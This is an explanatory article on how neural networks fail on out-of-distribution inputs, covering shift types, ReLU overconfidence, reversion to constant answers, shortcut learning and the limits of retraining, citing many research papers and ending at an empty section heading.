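# Out-of-distribution inputs: how neural networks fail on them and why retraining may not fix it

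## What makes an input out of distribution?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers train it by running a large collection of examples through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs match the known answers. An input is in distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as those examples, and out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A chest X-ray classifier trained on one hospital's images receives OOD inputs when a second hospital with a different scanner starts using it, and a driving system trained on dry roads receives them in its first snowstorm. A standard network has no way to reject an input, so it still produces an answer, often a wrong one and sometimes with high confidence.

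Most controlled experiments on out-of-distribution inputs use image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this work.

### How a classifier is trained

A training example pairs an input x, such as the pixel values of a chest X-ray, with a label y, such as "pneumonia". The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of the last inner layer are called features. The chest X-ray network that Cohen, Hashir and colleagues built for *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) turned every image into a list of 1,024 features.

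The output layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the highest of these is the softmax confidence. The probabilities always sum to one over the classes in the training data, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

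Training uses a number called the loss to measure how bad an output is, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if that probability is 84% and about 3.2 if it is 4%. Training tries to make the average loss over all training examples small. For each small batch of examples, the computer calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little that way (a gradient step). It usually goes through the whole collection many times.

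Developers keep some labelled examples out of this process. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual division into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to monitor progress, and a test set that stays unused until training is over.

### The same-source assumption

A good test score matters only if it predicts how the network will do later, on inputs nobody has labelled. This prediction depends on training and test examples coming from the same distribution, a condition Zhao (2026) calls a contract in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The training distribution describes how likely the source of the training examples is to produce different pairs of inputs and labels.

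Under that contract the reasoning is short. When a network misclassifies an example, the correct class has received at most half the probability, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 therefore means that the network got at most about 7% of the examples wrong. To get from these examples to future ones, take a finished network whose true error rate on the training distribution is p, and test it on N fresh examples. Each example is like the toss of a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error rate can stray:

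P(|measured error − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

With 10,000 test examples, the chance of being off by two percentage points or more is below 0.1%.

The training examples are weaker evidence, because training chose the weights to suit them. A guarantee based on them has to hold for every network that training could have returned, and the margin of error grows with the logarithm of the number of such networks. Zhao notes that bounds based on counting parameters are often vacuous for modern deep networks, so in practice people trust the held-out set. But Castro and colleagues point out that developers who reuse a test set over many rounds leak information from it into training, which makes the reported score less accurate.

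The quantity p in the inequality is an error rate under the training distribution only. Suppose a function f fits the training inputs x₁, …, x_N perfectly. Then f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_N) also fits them perfectly for any number c, because the added term is zero at every training point. At any other point, the term can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of c. Fresh test examples from the training source would expose a bad choice of c in regions where that source produces inputs, but could never reveal errors in regions it doesn't reach.

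Zhao proves the general version using a set A of inputs that occur in use but never in training, and two labelling rules that agree outside A and give opposite answers on it. Both rules produce the same training data, so any learning procedure returns the same network for both, and that network is wrong on each input in A under one rule or the other. If A makes up 30% of the inputs in use, the network's error rate is at least 15% under at least one of the rules, however much more data is collected from the old source.

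Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, point out that without further assumptions, outputs on OOD inputs can be arbitrarily bad. Good outputs are not guaranteed, but networks often do handle moderately unfamiliar inputs well enough, because the old source and the new one share regularities. Relying on this means assuming something about how the two sources are related, and the test score is no evidence for that assumption.

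### Kinds of shift

The term "out of distribution" means that an input's source differs from the source of the training data, but it doesn't specify how. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error, where the change may be in the starting conditions, the sensors, the behaviour of the environment or the reward. For classifiers, the standard distinctions are between changes in the inputs X, the labels Y and the relation between them. A chest X-ray classifier with two labels, "healthy" and "pneumonia", can encounter all of these changes.

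Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the correct label for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, the contrast and noise in its images change, but a radiologist would still reach the same diagnosis from the same image. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) produced such shifts with PadChest, a large public collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, by varying the share of images from one scanner or the share of female patients.

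Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, an epidemic might raise the share of pneumonia among the hospital's X-rays from 10% to 40%. Each type of case looks the same as before, but an ambiguous image is now more likely to show pneumonia. If the network correctly gave a certain shadow a 30% chance of being pneumonia before the epidemic, Bayes' rule now puts the chance at 72%. This correction requires only the new proportions, not retraining. However, Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the scanner actually caused the shift can make the network's probabilities much less accurate, and that methods that harmonise images from different scanners do not correct for a change in prevalence.

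Concept shift changes the labelling rule itself, P(Y|X). Radiologists at another hospital may define pneumonia differently, so the same image gets a different label. Cohen and colleagues trained models on four large public X-ray collections, with more than 200,000 images, and concluded that differences in labels were a bigger obstacle than differences in images. When others relabelled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, agreement on pneumonia was as low as 10% on the F1 score, where 100% is complete agreement. Cohen and colleagues suggest reading the output of a model trained on the NIH labels as "NIH Pneumonia", a category defined by its training data. The low agreement could reflect different definitions, labelling mistakes or both, and agreement scores alone cannot distinguish them. Either cause has the same effect on the network, and Castro and colleagues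 see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to classes the network was not trained to recognize. For example, a network that can only label X-rays "healthy" or "pneumonia" will mislabel one that shows a collapsed lung and no pneumonia. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat semantic shift as the central case for detectors, the rules that flag unfamiliar inputs, because the network should make no prediction on such inputs. Whether a shift is semantic depends on the labels as much as on the patient. If the labels were "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the second would be correct for the collapsed lung, and the shift would be covariate.

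Researchers use the names for kinds of shift inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classes both label shift and concept shift as "semantic", while Zhao uses the word for a change in a hidden nuisance factor that leaves the task the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts the arrival of a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift because it changes the patient population. For a classifier with no label for that disease, its arrival is also a semantic shift. In practice, shifts also occur together. A move to a new hospital can alter the scanner, the mix of patients and the labelling habits at once.

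### Near, far and merely rare

OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Inputs that closely resemble the training classes are called near-OOD, and those that clearly do not are called far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detectors, separates the two by kind of shift. Its near-OOD images belong to new classes but share the style of the training images, while its far-OOD images also differ visibly in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the near-OOD images are similar photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD images include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures.

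In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built a medical version of this scale around a network that separates Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal people on T1-weighted brain MRI scans. Scans from a different machine and T2-weighted scans count as covariate shift. Brains with stroke damage or large tumours are near-OOD, and MRI scans of the heart and abdomen are far-OOD. By the strict definitions, CT scans of the same people's brains are only covariate-shifted, because the diagnoses do not change. But brain shrinkage, one of the signs the classifier depends on, is harder to see on CT, so Gutbrod and colleagues expected the classifier to be unreliable on these scans and classed them as near-OOD.

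The border between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a matter of judgement, and the scale is continuous. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a study of medical records in table form, multiplies a single measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000, which moves an ordinary patient gradually from near to far. It also counts a different age group as near-OOD and an entirely different dataset as far-OOD, while *OpenOOD* draws the line differently. A detector's score on "near-OOD" data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data were used.

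A rare input can still be in distribution. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on simpler, additive prediction models, distinguishes training samples that cover only part of the population's range from samples that cover all of it in distorted proportions. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 at an adult hospital shows a heart on the right side of the chest. A training set of 50,000 images from that hospital will contain about five of these, and a larger set will contain more. They are in distribution, even though they look unusual. An X-ray of a newborn is out of distribution because the hospital never takes one, and collecting more images there won't change that. Castro and colleagues note that giving some examples more weight can correct distorted proportions, but that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data.

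The same-source guarantee covers only average accuracy, so a network can still fail on rare patients who are in distribution. A network that fails on every right-sided heart loses one hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect.

### When the training data is much of the web

All these definitions require knowing what the training distribution was. That is feasible for a hospital's archive, but often not for models trained on billions of web pages or hundreds of millions of web images.

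For years, researchers trained image-recognition networks on ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs, and used sketches and paintings as OOD tests. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted the images in ImageNet and in LAION-200M, a collection of some 200 million captioned web images. At least 7.9% of the web collection, 16 million images, were drawings, paintings and similar renditions, against about 0.4% of ImageNet. Sketches are no longer a clear OOD test for a model trained on such a collection, because a high score may reflect training on sketches. The line between photographs and renditions is also blurred. When the researchers set their classifiers strictly enough to be right 98% of the time, they could not place about 64% of the web images in either group with certainty.

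Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that the idea of a single training distribution is too coarse for language models. Developers train these models in stages, first on general text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, then on human preferences, and each stage has its own distribution. A programming request in an unusual format may be familiar from the general text but not from the instruction stage. If the model fails on it, the cause may be a lack of practice in following such requests rather than a lack of knowledge. Outsiders often cannot check which stages covered an input, because companies do not publish the data. Wang and colleagues therefore call an input OOD if it is sufficiently improbable under the data of a stage that matters for the task. This definition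 works in principle, but applying it requires choosing a threshold and estimating the probability.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building a model whose training data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by a language model. The corpus should contain practically no spelling mistakes, so a story with typos is OOD by construction, and the share of misspelt words determines the size of the shift. The drawback is that this model is unlike the large models people use.

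### What "retraining" can mean

The obvious response to an unfamiliar input is to collect similar inputs, label them and train the network again. "Retraining" can refer to several different procedures, which differ in the weights they start from and the examples they include in the average loss.

Joint retraining starts from fresh random weights and uses old and new data together, so the new source becomes part of the training distribution. Cohen and colleagues found that a model trained on all their X-ray collections at once beat almost every model trained on a single one, and they attributed the gain to having the source of the test images in the training data. A hospital whose images were not included would not get this benefit. Joint retraining can also fail on the added cases. Two hospitals may label the same kind of image differently, in which case one output cannot match both labels.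 New images may also be too few to matter, since 500 among 100,000 old ones hardly affect the average loss.

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on new data only. It takes little compute, and it is sometimes the only option when privacy rules or storage limits make the old data unavailable. Because the average loss leaves out the old cases, a gradient step that ruins performance on them does not increase the loss. The network may therefore lose much of its earlier accuracy, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Cohen and colleagues object to fine-tuning on a hospital's own X-rays for a different reason. They argue that it probably fits the network to local labelling habits, which may not match what the images show.

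A warm start aims to save computation by continuing training from the existing weights, on old and new data together. It minimises the same average loss as joint retraining and differs only in its starting point. Yet Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm-started image classifiers fitted the training data as well as freshly initialised ones but did worse on held-out images, even though the old and new data came from the same source.

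## What does a standard network output far from its training data?

Two well-known results on this question seem to conflict, but they concern different ways of leaving the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common kind of classifier becomes almost 100% confident in one of its classes when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that networks' outputs tend to become less confident and more alike as images and texts grow less like the training data. Its tests included blurring and rotating images and replacing photographs with sketches.

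### Scaling an input without limit

The proof applies to networks whose nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any input, some of the network's units output zero and the rest pass on their sums. While this on-off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and the network is affine within each region.

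Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray, a straight line outward from the all-zero input. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never re-enters it. Because there are only finitely many, the ray must at some point enter a region and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k contains that region's weights for class k, ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the sum of the input values weighted by them, and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ draws ahead of the others at a steady rate. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, this growing lead drives the probability of that class towards 100%.

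Theorem 3.1 of the paper makes this precise. Suppose that no region has two classes with identical weights. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows without limit. The exceptions are inputs in directions where two classes tie exactly for the lead. The condition on the weights fails in a region where the output is constant, for example because every unit in some layer is off. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since nothing in normal training would make it fail in all the outermost regions.

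If a two-class network has logits of 0.5r and 0.1r at distance r along some ray, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4r)), which is 0.60 at r = 1, 0.98 at r = 10 and 0.99999 at r = 30. A common way to make a classifier less confident is to divide all its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10, the confidence at r = 10 drops to 0.60, but it is back at 0.98 by r = 100 and at 0.99999 by r = 300. A higher temperature only increases the distance at which confidence becomes high, and it lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network is highly confident on distant inputs.

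Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. But when the researchers reduced these values to the maximum, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. For SVHN, a factor of 28 pushes about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the network was confidently classifying images that were almost entirely white.

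Hoffmann and Klein (2026) proved in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* that scaling only some of the input values is enough. The values that stay fixed add a constant to each unit in the first layer, so the network acts like another ReLU network that receives only the growing values. In their application, the growing value is time. They trained a network on scans from 2005 to 2008 to predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and its date, and tested it on scans that participants from those years had between 2016 and 2022. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 percentage points to 52.

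The gap between confidence and accuracy can also grow because accuracy falls, so a large gap does not show that confidence reached the theorem's limit. On simulated patients with a ten-stage disease, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% outside the training period, and the gap was 64 points. The network was badly overconfident, but its average confidence was therefore at most 78%, well short of certainty.

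Hoffmann and Klein reduced the problem with a Bayesian last layer, which averages predictions over many plausible values of the output weights instead of using a single set. This cut the gap from 64 points to 39 in the simulation and from 52 to 38 on the real scans. Adding each patient's earlier scans brought the gap on the real data down to 18 points. The test on real scans had only 92 observations from 42 people. Hoffmann and Klein also used some data from outside the training period to decide how widely the weights should vary, and the method might help less without such data.

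### Networks that become uncertain far away

Overconfidence at a distance is a property of the network's design, and other designs avoid it. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example x_l contributes to the logits in proportion to exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), which fades quickly with distance. Far from all examples the logits are nearly zero, and softmax gives every class about the same probability. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues specifies how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

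r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. For ten classes, A = 100 and γ = 1, all the probabilities lie between 9% and 11% as soon as r exceeds 2.64. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

They also tried two ways of training ordinary networks to be less confident. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss increases with the network's highest class probability on them. Some noise images are made of random pixels, and others are training images with their pixels shuffled. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first alters each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible, and then penalises confidence on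 the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in distribution) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

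CEDA and ACET both brought confidence on plain noise down to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. A search near the noise images then found inputs on which CEDA was overconfident, while ACET's confidence stayed low. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.9% for both standard training and CEDA, and 8.4% for ACET. Training on noise also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, but not on the near-OOD images, which were photographs of other objects.

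The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. Scaling up noise still brought the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence, though the median factor required was 45, compared with 8 without ACET. For CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 with or without ACET.

### Straight lines in regression

Regression networks predict a number instead of a class and have no softmax to keep their output between 0 and 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images. If a scene is brighter than any in the training data, the network could output an extreme voltage.

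ReLU networks are affine in their outermost regions, so their predictions must eventually follow a straight line along any ray. This argument does not reveal where the straight part begins, which could be far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost at once. Just outside the training range, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along rays. They also proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error. If v is a direction and t the distance travelled along it, then for any further step h

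f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t → ∞

where β_v is a constant slope for that direction, and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true relationship is close to linear along rays. In the experiments, networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but did well on linear ones. Even for linear functions, the choice of training data matters. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network recovers a linear function if it has enough examples and they cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input variables to positive values, or held one constant, errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest this may be one reason misleading correlations harm extrapolation. For example, if camels appear only in deserts, the training data lacks the combinations of animal and background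 needed to tell the two apart.

Networks with other activation functions make different errors. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the tangent at x = 3, which is 6x − 9, so it predicts about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, flattened at about 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other.

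GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Of 15 trained GELU networks, 14 diverged in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and goes to zero in the other, but a trained network contains some units that grow in each direction. At x = 200 and x = −200, one of the 14 returned about 1,100 and 1,180 instead of 40,000. Xu and colleagues proved their result only for ReLU, and this experiment indicates that GELU networks have a similar problem.

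### Drifting towards the best constant answer

Kang and colleagues started from a different question, namely what happens when realistic inputs with many dimensions gradually become less familiar. Their hypothesis is that the outputs approach the optimal constant solution, the best single answer for someone who cannot see the input:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) · [L(f, y_1) + … + L(f, y_N)]

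Here y_1 to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss. For a classifier with the usual loss, f* assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For a regression network trained with squared error, f* is the average label. This constant answer is usually but not always cautious. If 90% of a hospital's training X-rays come from healthy patients, a classifier that outputs f* will give a patient a 90% probability of being healthy.

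The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions. They added noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, replaced ImageNet photographs with sketches and artistic renditions, and swapped product photos of household objects for clip art. Other tests used skin images from patients in a different country, blurred faces, new varieties of familiar animals and objects, and Amazon reviews by different customers.

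A simple second classifier measured the size of each shift. It was trained to distinguish the training inputs from the test inputs, using features from a separate network. The OOD score was the average probability it gave that the test inputs came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. Outputs tended to be closer to the constant solution when the score was higher, for both image and text networks and for three losses.

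Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set from one narrow part of the training distribution would receive a high score, even though the network might handle it perfectly well. The Amazon result deserves extra caution because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant solution.

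Kang and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar inputs simply shrink a network's outputs, which would give every class a similar probability because the logits would be near zero. They trained networks to predict both a number and the uncertainty around it. As the inputs drifted from the training data, the predicted uncertainty increased towards that of the constant solution, which shrinking outputs cannot explain.

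In their explanation, a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions among its possible input features, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions. Features of unfamiliar images fit them less well, so multiplying by the layer's weights gives smaller results. This loss of signal builds up from layer to layer, leaving the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, the network's output was close to the constant solution. They saw the same pattern in rotated digits, in noisy photographs and in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

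They also proved that, in a simplified type of deep ReLU network, the final output is small if the features at some layer have almost no component along one particular direction. The measurements support the hypothesis that this is true of the features of OOD inputs, but it has not been proved.

Later measurements of feature size are mixed. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports a two-feature classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, in which the features of house-number images gathered near zero. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), however, natural photographs from outside the ImageNet classes tended to have larger features than ImageNet images. OOD inputs therefore don't always have small features. This doesn't refute the explanation, since large features can still produce small logits if they point in directions that the output weights barely use.

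Kang and colleagues also report two clear exceptions. When they altered digits specifically to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant solution. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant solution, but scattering extreme pixel values over them moved the predictions away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy faces contained more of a cue the network used, which would explain why its predictions did not move towards the average.

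### When each result applies

Blurring or rotating a photograph keeps every pixel within its normal range but removes or scrambles the patterns that the network responds to. Scaling, by contrast, amplifies whatever response the input already produces. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

The CIFAR-10 results in the table are consistent with both papers. Confidence fell from 95% on familiar images to between 76% and 83% on house numbers, other objects and noise, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But the constant solution has a confidence of 10%, so the network had moved only a small part of the way toward it and was still far too confident. Reversion tends to increase as inputs get further from the training data, and a moderately unfamiliar image can still receive a confident wrong label.

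Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by limiting the claim of divergence to regression networks without normalisation (steps inside the network that keep its numbers in a standard range). One of their reasons is that softmax probabilities are bounded and so cannot diverge. This does not remove the conflict for classifiers, because under Theorem 3.1 the probability approaches 100%, which is within the bounds. Their point about normalisation is stronger, though it depends on the type of normalisation.

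Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If an input becomes a thousand times larger, the values in the first layer and their standard deviation grow by almost the same factor, so the normalised values barely change. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, doesn't cancel this growth, because after training it scales and shifts values by fixed amounts. A ReLU network that uses it is therefore still affine in each region.

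Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide regression network keeps its average prediction bounded, however extreme the input. Without one, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, because other weights fit the training data equally well but still produce predictions that grow without limit.

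In a practical test, the researchers trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then applied them to larger proteins. The networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in the larger proteins, and those without it explained 31%. All of them explained about 60% on small proteins. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction will still be wrong if the true trend continues upward. A classifier with bounded logits can also still be very confident, since a logit lead of 10 over a single rival class gives a confidence of 99.995%.

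A deliberate search can also find images far from the training data that get high confidence, even with pixel values in the normal range. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image, changed one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and kept each change that raised the probability of a chosen class. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The images were still almost entirely black, with 1.3% and 3.6% of their pixels changed, respectively.

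The researchers then retrained the networks with such images as an additional class. This made ResNet-50 resistant to an older attack that starts from full noise, and the attack's median confidence fell from 80% to 3%. But with 150,000 attempts, the single-pixel method still reached 99.7% confidence on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16. Reverting to a cautious answer may therefore offer some protection against accidental drift, but little against an attacker who can query the network many times.

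### Choosing the answer a network falls back on

The constant solution depends on the loss and the labels, so developers can choose a loss and labels that make it a safe answer. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a network could classify an image or abstain. A correct label scored 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. They trained one network to predict the score of each option and chose the option with the highest predicted score. With ten equally common classes, choosing any particular class scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average and abstaining scores 0, so a network that reverts to these averages will abstain.

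On four image datasets, the score-predicting network and a standard classifier scored about the same on familiar images. As the shift increased, the score-predicting network abstained more often and outscored the classifier by a growing margin. But the classifier is a weak baseline, because none of its training examples were labelled "abstain" and it almost never abstained. Under these scoring rules, labelling an image is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so an obvious alternative is to abstain whenever softmax confidence is below 80%. The comparison included only one version of this method, which the researchers had calibrated on the shifted images themselves to serve as an upper limit. The score-predicting network came fairly close to it. The experiment shows that the choice of loss can change how a network behaves on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show that predicting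 scores is better than a simple confidence threshold.

Language models also seem to fall back on a default, but theirs reflects the answers given to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model already trained on general text, on questions and answers. Some of the questions required facts that the model did not know. It could not learn to derive those answers, but it could reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually had. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers made B the correct answer to half of the unfamiliar training questions and C the correct answer to the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities then approached 50% each for B and C.

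The same approach can teach a model to answer "I don't know". When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with that phrase, the model used it more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, how often the model used the phrase no longer depended on familiarity. Rewards had a similar effect. When a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, it abstained more often.

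## Why do networks fail on realistic shifts, and has scale fixed it?

Many of the inputs that networks fail on look ordinary. A network trained on photographs of cows in pastures may mislabel a sharp, well-lit photograph of a cow on a beach, because it learned to rely partly on the grass. The grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of the same problem, reliance on shortcuts.

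*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that was meant to diagnose skin lesions and relied strongly on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. But a network meant to help with diagnosis has to work on lesions that nobody has marked yet.

### A background that is right 95% of the time

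Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and each animal appears in half of the photographs. In the training data, the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs, with cows on grass and camels on sand. In deployment, it matches in only 50%, so the background gives no information about the animal. The network can also use the animal's shape, which indicates the right animal in 90% of photographs in both settings. For simplicity, assume that the two cues' errors are independent.

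In the training data, grass makes a cow 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as a camel, and a cow-like shape makes it 0.90/0.10 = 9 times as likely. If both cues indicate a cow, the odds are 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. If the background indicates a cow but the shape indicates a camel, the odds of a cow are 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. The network with the lowest average loss therefore always predicts the animal that matches the background, and the shape affects only its confidence.

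This network scores 95% on test images from the training source. In use, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while its average confidence is still 84%. A network that used only the shape would score 90% in both settings, but it would score lower than this one on every test set from the training source. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, so collecting more of the same data won't stop the network from learning it.

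### How a simple cue can crowd out a better one

Now suppose the shape identifies the animal perfectly. The best network would use it and score 100%, but training may not find that network. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of each example's gradient on the logits is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives the correct animal. At the start the network gives each animal 50%, so the average gradient towards using the shape is 0.5. If the network learns the background first, it gives the correct animal 95% in the 95% of photographs where the background matches, and 5% in the rest. The average gradient is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of what it was. A large network may also memorise the few photographs with the wrong background, which lowers the training loss without teaching it anything about shape.

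*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested the strength of this preference for simple cues. Its images combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and each part predicted the label. Every network tested reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomising the photographs made no difference. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so they were learnable. In artificial data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, networks again relied only on the simple cue. Randomising it reduced their accuracy to chance, even though the other 249 cues still predicted the label.

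These datasets are extreme because each cue in them was enough, or almost enough, to predict the label on its own. They show which cue networks tend to use when several would work, but not how often several would work in real photographs.

Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that it can arise during training. The proof covers two-layer networks that start from small weights and learn by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A few units come to dominate the network, and the bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero. The paper therefore hypothesises that networks trained to a very small loss are harder to fine-tune for new tasks.

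*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rival explanation, that the preference comes from the network's design. Networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions because of activation functions such as ReLU. If that is the main cause, changing the training algorithm will not help much. The experiments with digits and photographs fit both explanations, since the result was the same across several architectures and training algorithms.

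### Equally accurate networks that fail differently

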